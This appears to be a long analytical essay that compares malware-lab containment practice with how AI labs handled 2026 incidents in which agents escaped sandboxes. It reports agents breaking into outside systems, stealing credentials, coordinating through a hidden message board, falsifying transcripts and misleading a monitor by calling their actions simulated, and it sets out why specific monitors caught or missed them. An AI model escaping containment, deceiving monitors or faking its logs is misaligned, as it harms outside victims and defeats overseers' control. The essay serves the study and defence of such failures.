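Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task is solvable, which would have mattered at OpenAI. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so dropping them would probably have removed most of the motive for the attack. But METR notes that it isn't always easy to tell whether someone could exploit a given software flaw, so some of the 198 may be solvable but very hard. A lab that kept only the tasks its models had already solved would lose the ones that best show whether a new model is more capable.

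### Automatic limits and outside warnings

GQ produced hourly and daily reports that listed each infected machine's connections by verdict. An unusually high number of forwarded connections could mean a mistake in the rules. GQ also automatically capped connection rates and let analysts set triggers that shut down or reset a machine. One common trigger shut down any machine that sent too many connection requests per minute to the same recipient.

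Connection counts can look normal when something is wrong. Some of GQ's bots made many email connections but never sent a message, because the fake mail server followed the email standard too strictly for them. The only harm was lost data. At OpenAI, network controls correctly blocked an agent's direct connection on July 9, but the agent got out another way shortly afterward. A count of blocked attempts would have recorded the block as a success.

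GQ's most independent check compared the lab's internet addresses with public blacklists of computers that send spam. A lab appears on a blacklist only after an outsider has noticed it, so the warning comes late, but it doesn't depend on the analysts having written the right rules. The team learned from this check that Waledac's supposedly harmless test message had given the lab away.

AI labs have no similar list to consult, and their victims may not notice an attack. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected Claude's intrusion. Hugging Face did notice an attack, and its investigation found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI learned this only after sending Hugging Face the stolen credentials on July 20. A shared contact point for attacks that seem to come from AI labs might have linked the two investigations sooner, too late to help Hugging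 Face but perhaps early enough to prevent the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

### Alerts that did not stop the test

AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Much therefore depends on how quickly a lab notices an escape and what it does next.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped,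 and it continued for another week, until the package service crashed.

The next alert came on July 5. Responders took the package service offline after finding signs that agents had taken administrator control of it. But hacking tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders handling incidents had not yet understood the significance of the message board. The security tools had worked both times, but OpenAI seems to have lacked a clear rule about when an alert should end a test.

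An alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19 finally led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym tests, but by then they had become difficult to stop. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. At 16:50, an agent took over part of the test environment. OpenAI took until July 23 to shut down the work it knew of that involved the prototype's model family, and it found and shut down one more checkpoint on July 29.

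AISI reacted much faster. Its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. Their job was easier because they had to deal with 122 runs rather than tens of thousands of agents, and nothing had broken out of the sandbox.

But the alert was partly luck. AISI had no monitoring designed for the test. Its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. If it had used an ordinary connection, it might have continued for longer than three days. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

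### Who has to prove what after an alert?

OpenAI's new procedure relies on monitors that read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the test. The responders on June 27 had already confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have required them to pause the test eleven days before agents got online for the attack on Hugging Face. Notification and the decision could take up to 30 minutes each, but an hour is short compared with the half day or so that the agents needed to gain administrator access there.

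The rule still relies on someone responding to the alert. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds soon, and on tools to halt all tests of a given kind at once. GQ could already shut down a machine without human approval in 2011. Its analysts could accept false alarms because they could easily reset the machine and run the sample again.

Anthropic's new monitor for hacking tests also ends the task without waiting for a person. A false alarm wastes one run, which seems a minor loss.

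Monitoring is more complicated during training, because a model that gets better rewards by slipping past a monitor may learn to evade it. Anthropic says it modified the version of its monitor used in training to avoid encouraging this. Automatic warnings also do little good if people dismiss them. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes treated its monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for longer.

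### Searching the transcripts afterwards

Anthropic's first search for incidents, in July, covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It used AI agents to search so that it could disclose any incidents quickly. The agents found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also came from machines with internet access. One of these contained the January incident. Anthropic discovered the missed transcripts in August while assembling transcripts for METR, so preparing for an outside review helped even before the review began.

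The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four is a useful but modest check on the search. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find four out of four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, so an incident of a different kind could be harder to find. The result makes many more cases like these unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a few.

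In a separate check of its recent internal tests of unreleased models, Anthropic found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox software to reach outside systems. It did find various configuration mistakes that models had made use of, though none led to a break-in outside the sandbox. A lab most needs to find cases like these, because it can fix the mistake before anyone gets hurt.

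A search is also reliable only if the transcripts are accurate. OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts to fool the test's scorer. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the falsification it saw was on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two refer to different records.

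GQ avoided this problem by recording traffic on its gateway, outside the infected machines. It kept one record of traffic within each experiment and another at the lab's connection to the internet. AI labs could do the same and compare the network record with the transcript. A connection that appears in only one of them would be a reason to stop the test, even if nothing in the transcript looked suspicious.

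### Which monitors would have caught the incidents?

Anthropic replayed three of its four incidents, all but the one from January, to see which of its monitors would have detected them. The monitor it built after the incidents caught the behaviour reliably. That is encouraging but unsurprising, since Anthropic designed it to catch sandbox escapes. The results for monitors built for other purposes are more informative.

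| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers, judging actions only | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode, which reviews each action before it runs | 66% of actions blocked | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, reading reasoning and actions | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% | Incident flagged |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | Nothing flagged |

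The hacking classifiers would have ended all three runs, since a single flag ends a session. They would also end almost any legitimate hacking test. When Anthropic ran them on the full transcripts, the opening instructions triggered them, probably because those instructions described a hacking exercise.

Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool, blocks dangerous actions but lets the model continue. In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Auto mode mostly failed with the research model, perhaps because auto mode is instructed not to interfere with capture-the-flag tasks and the attack looked like one.

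The offline monitor reads transcripts after the event. It uses Claude Opus 4.8 to flag actions and a second stage to filter the flags. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing in its reasoning that everything was simulated, and the monitor treated that as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcripts, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

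Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would be a mistake, though. The research model's incident came to light in the replay only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm, which wasn't clear from its actions alone. A lab should run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises a flag. That would roughly double the cost and produce more false alarms, but each run alone would have missed one of these incidents.

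OpenAI ran similar replays and found that its auto-review system, which has a second model check risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. The company also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the agents first got online about three days before that break-in, and they attacked a customer's application at Modal on July 9. An alert one day before the break-in could have been early enough to protect Hugging Face but too late to protect the Modal customer.

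All these replays test monitors on attacks that the labs already understood. They are most useful when a monitor fails, because the failure reveals a specific weakness. Anthropic is making its offline monitor harder to mislead and has added another classifier to watch for similar incidents in the meantime.

### Reviews by outsiders

METR had raised concerns before the July incidents in its first Frontier Risk Report, which studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. A rogue deployment is a broader worry than a leaky test environment, but the hidden message board at OpenAI partly resembled one.

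METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the most detailed outside review of any of the incidents so far. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models to run the analysis. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. But METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

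METR also disclosed a conflict of interest that any invited reviewer faces. It knew that its report might discourage companies from letting outsiders investigate in future, and it says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible, but it is also a good argument for reviews that a company can't refuse.

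Access has improved since then. In September, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident periods and to employees who could share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. AISI also plans a METR review of its own incident.

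A narrower review shows how much access matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version also included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

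METR is doing most of this work, and it also tests models itself. In an August security update, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. It also wants reviews to become routine. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the worst cases, it wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data. Both may be needed to find out why an agent did what its transcripts show.

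### What is voluntary and what is law

All these reviews depended on the company or institute agreeing to them, and so will the next step in the United States. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadline implements a voluntary White House accord from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

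The standards could require a lab to verify a sandbox before each test or to stop a test after an unexplained alert. They would also need to cover contractors such as Irregular, which built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents but is not one of the six companies.

Some reporting duties are already law, but they cover few containment failures. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the known break-ins of 2026 would not have qualified on that ground. The Act also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their transcripts, so that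 provision may have applied to them.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from cyberattacks and report serious incidents. Neither law specifically requires a lab to have an outsider confirm that a sandbox is sealed before a test begins.

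## How are live samples shared, and can models be shared the same way?

Outsiders can't test a dangerous program unless somebody gives them access to it. Antivirus companies have had this problem since about 1990. One company often receives a new virus before its competitors do, and their customers are at risk until the competitors get a copy too. But every copy is another chance for the virus to escape or reach someone who will misuse it.

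### Sharing with people one knows

The Computer Antivirus Research Organization (CARO), an informal group of researchers, started in December 1990 with fewer than ten members. By 1994 it had nearly 30, according to founding member Skulason in *CARO* (1994). People joined as individuals, so a member who changed jobs stayed in the group and the old employer couldn't name a replacement. Members voted on each applicant, and any one member could veto. An application also failed if too many members abstained, which usually happened when few knew the applicant. CARO automatically turned away known virus writers and people who only wanted to collect viruses.

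When CARO members met, they sometimes connected their laptops to a portable server and swapped samples over their own small network. Each member kept a separate collection. CARO had no official collection, though some outsiders claimed to have obtained it.

Personal trust is hard to replace with a faster system. Rapid Exchange of Virus Samples (REVS) distributed urgent samples without relying on trust between individual researchers. FitzGerald, in *Show me the Virrii!* (2004), reported that REVS died out because too many influential researchers wouldn't share samples on those terms. A similar service replaced it, but let senders see who would receive a sample and exclude anyone they didn't trust.

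Suppliers also relied on trust to control what recipients did with their copies. ESET's *Giving samples to charity* (2008) explains that a tester could pass on a sample only on terms acceptable to whoever had supplied it. A tester who broke this rule would get no more samples. Losing access is a much more serious penalty for someone who needs new samples every day than for someone who wanted a single program and already has it.

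The closed system also had drawbacks. In their 2006 talk *Malware Repository Requirements*, Vixie and Dagon complained that companies often saw too much sharing as a competitive disadvantage, and that every collection was incomplete because it reflected its owner's way of catching malware. Newcomers also wasted effort. In *Déjà vu all over again* (2007), Hicks pointed out that new groups fighting spyware and phishing were writing their own rules for vetting members and handling samples, although antivirus researchers had already worked out such rules.

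### From posted disks to the password "infected"

Under the 2007 plan for the DETER testbed, researchers would have to send malware on a clearly marked disc or external drive, ideally with a description of its contents. The malware would be encrypted, and the testbed's main control server would keep the key, so someone with only the disc or drive could not run it.

Ostrenga and colleagues took the ban on internet transfers from antivirus researchers, who generally avoided sending malware online, even encrypted, for fear of releasing it by accident. Opinion was already divided, though, and EICAR, a European antivirus institute, advised in *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006) that a researcher could send strongly encrypted samples to a trusted colleague over the internet without any real risk. EICAR seems to have been right, provided the encryption is strong and the sender has the right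 address, because an encrypted file can't infect anything. Portable drives have also spread plenty of malware.

Researchers commonly share a sample in a zip archive with the password "infected", which is much weaker protection than strong encryption. Ghetto Forensics (2014) says this keeps ordinary people from running the file by accident and antivirus scanners from detecting it and blocking its delivery. The password was never meant to be secret, so it doesn't stop a thief from opening the archive.

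A zip archive locked with the usual password, "infected", no longer reliably gets past scanners. Gmail blocked one in 2014, and Zeltser notes in *How to Share Malware Samples With Other Researchers* that antivirus tools now try the password themselves. He prefers the password "malware", partly because researchers are so used to typing "infected" that they may do it without thinking about what they are opening. Even with a password, a standard zip archive also reveals the names and checksums of the files inside. The 7-Zip format can hide the names, but the sender usually has to turn that option on.

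### Archives open to strangers

Companies still exchange samples directly, but the process can be clumsy. G DATA's *A modern Sample Exchange System* (2020) describes partners packing a day's samples into one huge archive. Recipients could spend hours downloading and unpacking it before they knew what was inside.

VirusTotal, a website owned by Google, lets anyone upload a suspicious file and get a report from more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists. In return, antivirus companies get new samples. VirusTotal's *How it works* explains that partners and "qualified" paying customers can search the collection and get harmful files. In October 2025, the cheapest paid plan with downloads started at $5,000 a year, and security companies that didn't contribute a scanner couldn't use the standard plans.

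Criminals also used VirusTotal, to check that scanners would miss their malware. Danchev's *Quality and Assurance in Malware Attacks* (2008) reports that one malware kit had this check built in. In early 2008, VirusTotal removed the option to keep an uploaded file from being distributed, so criminals who tested their malware there risked handing it to antivirus companies.

Other archives vary in how much they restrict access. VirusShare admits people by invitation only. MalwareBazaar holds more than 1.1 million samples, which people can download for free. According to Security Affairs, its founder wanted researchers to be able to share samples without download limits or expensive subscriptions.

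The case for open archives is strong when the malware is already attacking people. Publishing another copy gives criminals little they don't already have, while a student or a small company may have no other way to get one. MalwareBazaar's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* reports about 100 million automated requests in 30 days in 2024 and says the archive has helped police in major operations against cybercrime. The request count shows demand rather than benefit, but it suggests that paid services and private groups were leaving many people out.

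Even MalwareBazaar asks people not to upload file infectors, which spread by inserting themselves into other programs, or worms. The FAQ gives no reason, but the rule helps keep out samples that could do the most damage if a careless user released one.

### Sharing a description instead of the sample

Defenders often don't need the malware itself. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If one company publishes the hash of a malicious file, others can search their computers for the same file without receiving it. In *MALWARE Bazaar*, Stevens describes posting a sample's hash with a link to its VirusTotal entry, so that readers with a subscription could download the sample.

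A hash identifies only exact copies of a file, and criminals can change the hash by altering a single byte. A rule written in YARA, a language for describing malware, instead lists features that a family of samples shares, such as pieces of text or code. The rule can catch a version nobody has seen before if that version keeps those features.

Written reports can be sensitive too, because they may identify a victim or describe an unfixed flaw. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from an international association of incident response teams, defines labels for how far a report may travel:

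| Label | Who may read the report |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Recipients must ask the source before sharing a report more widely, according to the *Data Handling Policy* of RH-ISAC, a group of retail and hospitality companies. The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) states that TLP labels aren't legally binding. Like the old rule about passing on samples, they work because people want to keep receiving reports.

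Some people ask for a live virus only to check whether their antivirus program is working. EICAR compares this to setting fire to the office dustbin to test the smoke detector. In the early 1990s, CARO members wrote a harmless alternative, a 68-character program that antivirus companies agreed to treat as a virus. It only prints a message when run, and it is short enough for a help desk to read out over the phone.

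*The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from AMTSO, an industry group that sets standards for antivirus tests, warns that detecting the test file shows that a scanner is installed and running, but not that it would catch a real virus. A worm once exploited the agreement to detect this file by starting its own code with the same characters, and many products reported it as the harmless test file. In 2003, EICAR and the antivirus companies tightened the definition so that only a few blank characters could follow the original 68.

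### Ransomware published for education

In August 2015, the Turkish programmer Utku Sen published the source code of Hidden Tear, a working ransomware program, for anyone to download. Sen wanted to give students an example to learn from and to undermine criminals who sold ransomware. Sen expected unskilled attackers to choose the free program, and had deliberately put a flaw in it that would let victims recover their files.

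The plan worked in some cases. Tripwire's *Hidden Tear Project* describes a Brazilian version whose distributor demanded about $500 but had never saved the keys, so paying would have achieved nothing. Sen used the flaw to help the victims. Securelist's *Hidden tear and its spin offs*, from the antivirus company Kaspersky, examined 24 variants and found that the copycats hadn't fixed the program's bugs. Most were rare, and there were few victims at that point.

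Sen also published a related project, EDA2, which went worse. It had a back door into the server where attackers would store their victims' keys. Criminals used EDA2 to build ransomware called Magic and put their server on a free hosting service. The host shut the server down after a complaint, so Sen could no longer reach the keys. The criminals then demanded that Sen remove the code for both projects and pay three bitcoins in return for helping the victims. Sen withdrew the projects, and the criminals gave decryption details to victims who asked.

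By then, withdrawing the code could do little. GitHub users had made hundreds of copies of Hidden Tear, and attackers removed the flaw from some versions. Other versions destroyed files outright. *Hidden Tear Ransomware Still Wreaking Havoc* (2017) reports that, according to a McAfee researcher, nearly 30% of the new ransomware the company found in June 2017 derived from Hidden Tear. That is a share of new programs, not victims, and some of the attackers would have used other ransomware anyway, but it is still a poor result for a project meant to reduce the harm.

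Kaspersky objected that researchers didn't need Hidden Tear to understand how ransomware works. Sen's project also differed from an open archive such as MalwareBazaar, which collects programs that criminals are already using. Sen gave them a new one, with source code that made it easy to change. Sen now offers the code only to researchers who write from a university or company address, according to the project's page, utkusen's *hidden-tear* (2015). This is roughly the kind of check CARO made before sharing anything.

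### Sending samples and weights abroad

Export law can restrict sharing even between people who trust each other. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls, added tools for creating and controlling "intrusion software" to its control list. Security researchers feared they would need a licence to explain an attack to a colleague abroad. In 2017, the members exempted technical information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a security incident.

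The exemption helps defenders who are dealing with a known flaw or an attack, but a routine test of an unreleased model is not a response to either. The exemption also doesn't settle how to treat a model's weights. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, then announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Developers can avoid some of these questions by keeping the weights in their own country and letting foreign testers use the model remotely.

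### Testing a model without holding its weights

Malware labs have to hand over a sample if they want someone else to run it, but an AI developer can keep the weights and give the tester access through an API. The developer can then record every message, limit how much the tester uses the model and withdraw access at any time. This is even more control than the researchers who rejected REVS wanted.

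But keeping the weights doesn't contain the model's actions, as the incidents at Irregular showed, so the developer also needs to set conditions for the partner's sandbox.

In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It had paused outside hacking tests of these models after the July incidents, and it resumed them with the practices in place. Partners need a sealed sandbox, solvable tasks, clear limits in the prompt, and a monitor that runs throughout the test. The monitor has to check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against what the exercise permits. If the model goes beyond that, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

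These rules don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards, such as Fable 5. But some partners use Mythos 5 without hacking safeguards for work other than testing, and in August Anthropic was still developing similar practices for them. Until those practices are in place, the same model could be under strict rules in a test and looser ones in everyday use, although outsiders are equally exposed in both.

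The published practices rely on partners keeping their commitments, as antivirus researchers' agreements did. Anthropic could enforce some of these practices because it controls the interface. For example, it could refuse to start a session until an automatic test inside the sandbox had tried and failed to reach the internet. A company that sends a malware sample has no such control once the sample arrives.

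Interface access also limits what testers can learn. They can't examine the model's internal activity unless the developer provides tools for it, and they can't retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. They also have to trust that the developer has connected them to the right version. To address these limits, the developer could let vetted researchers work with the weights on the developer's computers. That is closer to DETER's plan than to posting a disk, and it keeps the weights in one place.

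### Should anyone publish an unsafe model?

Some companies publish their models' weights, and people have removed the refusal training from some of these models and posted the results online. Researchers have also published small models they trained to misbehave, so that others could study them. As with Hidden Tear, nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

Kaspersky's objection to Hidden Tear is less persuasive for models. Researchers could learn about ransomware from samples that criminals had already made, and they could read the code. A written description of a misbehaving model is a poor substitute for its weights, because researchers want to see what training changed inside the model. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus looked much like a well-behaved model in ordinary tests, so outside researchers would have good reason to try their own methods on it.

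It seems better to judge a release by how much it would add to what attackers can already do than by whether the model is "unsafe". If a researcher trains a small public model to give bad advice, publishing it probably adds little risk, because anyone with modest skills could have done the same. Releasing a helpful-only version of a leading closed model would be much worse than releasing Hidden Tear, because it would give everyone hacking abilities that they could otherwise get only through a company that can refuse or monitor their requests.

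A built-in safety feature wouldn't make such a release safe. Sen's flaw lasted only until someone edited it out, and people who have a model's weights can try to train away whatever the developer put in. Small models can't answer every research question because they may be incapable of the behaviour that matters most in large models. For large models, supervised access seems the better compromise, even though it lets the developer choose who gets access. Closed malware collections drew the same complaint.

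### What could stand in for a hash or a test file?

Recording a hash of a model's weights would let a lab and an outside reviewer confirm that they were discussing the same checkpoint, without revealing anything about the weights. Labs have described the models in the 2026 incidents with phrases such as "an early version" or "research prototype", which don't identify a specific checkpoint. A hash could also help a website recognise an exact copy of a stolen model, though not a retrained one.

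A model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, tools and classifiers, so the record should identify those too. But testers who use a model through an interface can't calculate the hash themselves, so they would have to trust the developer's record.

VirusTotal (2025) began showing its antivirus scan results for model files on Hugging Face, so that people could check a file before downloading it. The scans look for threats such as malicious code hidden in the file. They don't test what the model can do, so a model could pass and still be very good at writing malware.

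The closest thing to a detection rule may be a description of what agents did in an incident, such as which accounts they created or which addresses they contacted. Labs could share these details under a TLP label, so that others could search their own records for them. This would work best for agents from the same test, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. Labs could also exchange the instructions they give their monitors. A full transcript of a successful break-in may contain a working attack and the victim's passwords, so labs should handle it more like a sample than like a hash.

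Labs could more easily borrow the idea of a test file. They could agree on a harmless action that every monitor has to treat as an escape attempt, such as contacting an internet address reserved for the purpose. A simple script could perform the action inside the sandbox, with no model running, and the tester would see whether the monitor blocked it, ended the run and alerted a person. EICAR's file has a similar use for some organisations, which want to practise their procedures by staging a virus incident. Such a drill could have been useful at OpenAI, where staff received an alert in June but let the test continue.

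Passing the drill would show only that the alarm works, and a model could still escape in a way the monitor doesn't recognise. A model might also learn the drill signal and use it to disguise a real attempt, much as the worm did with EICAR's characters. To prevent that, the monitor should end the run whenever it detects the signal. Staff should treat the alert as real unless their own schedule, kept outside the sandbox, lists a drill for that moment.

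## What is destroyed after a test, and what is kept?

Malware labs generally keep the malware sample and destroy the machine it infected. DETER's designers planned to do this, GQ's analysts did it routinely, and archives such as MalwareBazaar exist only because researchers keep samples after use. A lab can easily replace an infected machine because it has a clean copy of the disk, but it may be unable to replace a sample once the malware's authors have moved on to a new version.

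### Why labs keep samples

Labs keep malware samples mainly so they can run them again. Kreibich and colleagues could set GQ to reset a machine and reinfect it from a stored copy if a spambot made no email connections for 30 minutes. In one activity report, GQ delivered Rustock to a single machine 21 times. An analyst who corrects the containment rules, or finds that someone mislabelled a sample, also needs the original sample to repeat the test.

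Old samples can make more sense later. The Intercept's *NSA Worker's Software Piracy May Have Exposed Him To Russian Spies* (2017) reports that Kaspersky found a suspicious file in March 2014 that matched no known group of attackers. It spent about a year collecting related files from customers in more than 40 countries before it had the whole toolset, which it attributed to an "Equation Group". Former employees of the US National Security Agency (NSA) told Reuters that the group was an NSA project.

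### Wiping the machines

Ostrenga and colleagues planned for the DETER testbed to clean up while the firewall around the experiment was still in place. When the researcher ended the experiment, the testbed would switch every machine off and on again and overwrite its disks with zeros, except the machine holding the malware archive, which it would only power down. Staff would then scan the wiped machines before anyone else could use them.

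The researcher's results would be on an external drive attached to the archive machine. To get them out, the testbed would restart that machine alone behind a firewall, scan and clean the chosen files, and copy them to the machine's own disk. It would release the files only after switching off the external drive. The drive would stay marked "dirty" and reserved for one project until staff had wiped and scanned it.

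Wiping the machines also erased the state of the experiment, so researchers could not pause it and continue later. They had to decide in advance what to save.

GQ needed six minutes to restore a physical machine. A controller cut the machine's power and restarted it over the network with a small Linux system, which downloaded a clean copy of Windows and wrote it to the disk. A second restart then loaded Windows. Kreibich and colleagues could also restore Windows from a hidden section of the machine's own disk, which took about ten minutes but could be done on all the machines at once. The network method seems safer, because malware could in principle alter a clean copy stored on the same disk.

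### What survives a wipe

Both labs rewrite disks, which doesn't remove malware hidden in firmware. The Equation Group's malware could reprogram hard drives, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did the NSA embed spyware in your computer?* lists Western Digital, Samsung and Seagate among the affected manufacturers. A drive's firmware carries out erase commands, so malicious firmware could report that the erase succeeded while leaving itself in place.

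Few labs will receive such a sample, since the Council counts only about 500 infected systems. But a lab that does should probably discard the hardware afterwards.

### Erasing data by destroying a key

The US government's current guidance on erasing storage is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology revised in September 2025. It advises organisations to set up a programme for erasing storage and, for most technical details, to follow an engineering standard called IEEE 2883, NSA specifications or another standard they have approved. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in the July draft of the revision, describe three methods:

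| Method | Protection | Is the drive still usable? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Stops simple attempts to recover the data, usually by overwriting it | Usually |
| Purge | Stops recovery even with the best laboratory techniques | Potentially |
| Destroy | Stops recovery even with the best laboratory techniques | No |

Overwriting a disk with zeros, as DETER planned, would normally count as clearing it, but this works less well on flash drives, which have spare storage that the user can't reach. In the draft's example, a drive holds 1,024 GB but the user can reach only 900 GB, and old data may remain anywhere on the drive. This is a minor problem for a malware lab, because a fragment of a worm in a spare cell won't run. It matters more for model weights or stolen passwords, which are valuable to anyone who can read them.

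Another way to purge a drive is cryptographic erasure. If the lab has encrypted the data, it can destroy the key and leave the scrambled data where it is. This typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the file. Chandramouli and Hibbard set some conditions:

- The lab must have encrypted the data before storing it. If it stored the data unencrypted first, old copies may remain readable.
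- The lab must destroy every copy of the key, including backups.
- The encryption must be strong, because an attacker still has the scrambled data to work on.

Cryptographic erasure may be the only practical way to destroy data in a cloud company's storage, because the customer can't get at the physical drives. The final guidance also clarifies when it may be acceptable to rely on keys held outside the storage device. A separate standard for erasing cloud and virtual storage is still under development, according to the industry association SNIA.

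NIST's guidance is about keeping data secret, so following it doesn't guarantee that a machine is free of malware. Destroying a drive's encryption key, for example, would not remove infected firmware.

### The archive that Kaspersky deleted

Sometimes a lab collects something it doesn't want to keep. In October 2017, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Russian government hackers had taken NSA hacking tools from a contractor who used Kaspersky's antivirus program at home (Krebs on Security, 2017). *The New York Times* then reported that Israeli intelligence officers had watched Russian hackers use Kaspersky's network to search computers for American secrets.

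Kaspersky Lab's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* gives the company's own account. The company's software was searching for Equation Group malware when it flagged an archive file on a customer's computer in the Baltimore area and automatically uploaded it. Besides malware, the archive contained source code and four documents with classification markings. An analyst reported this to the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who had the archive deleted.

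Kaspersky kept the individual malware files its scanner had detected and some detection records. It says it needed only the malware to protect customers and was worried about handling secret documents. It later told its analysts to delete any potentially classified material they collected by accident, and says it won't use such material even to write signatures.

Outside experts mostly accepted the reason for the deletion. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, told The Intercept that he would have immediately deleted source code marked as classified, but that he would find the explanation doubtful if the files had no markings. By 2017, the analyst could no longer recall exactly what the markings were, according to Vice's *Internal Kaspersky Investigation Says NSA Worker's Computer Was Infested with Malware*.

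The main dispute was over proof. Williams wanted logs showing when Kaspersky had uploaded and deleted the archive. emptywheel's *Kaspersky's Carrot-and-Stick TAO Compromise Incident Report* (2017), a post on a national security blog, objected that the company had shown only that the archive was no longer in storage, not when it was removed. Kaspersky also did not tell Vice when its deletion policy began. The dates matter because intruders broke into Kaspersky's network, which the company discovered in 2015. If the archive was still there during the break-in, Kaspersky may have deleted it too late to keep it from the intruders.

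Kaspersky denied passing the files to anyone and offered its data for an independent audit. An audit could confirm that the archive was gone, but would have trouble showing that nobody had copied it first. The company's investigators learned of the order to delete the archive only after noticing it was missing, so the company seems to have kept no clear record of the deletion.

The records Kaspersky did keep were more useful. They included 121 alerts for other malware on the same computer, including a back door installed in October 2014 with a pirated copy of Microsoft Office. Someone else could therefore have stolen the NSA's tools without Kaspersky's help. This doesn't disprove the newspapers' reports, but Kaspersky could argue it only because it still had detection records from three years earlier.

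### Locking down OpenAI's checkpoints

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI treated its prototype much as a malware lab treats a sample. By July 23, it had locked down the weights of the models in the prototype's family. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it.

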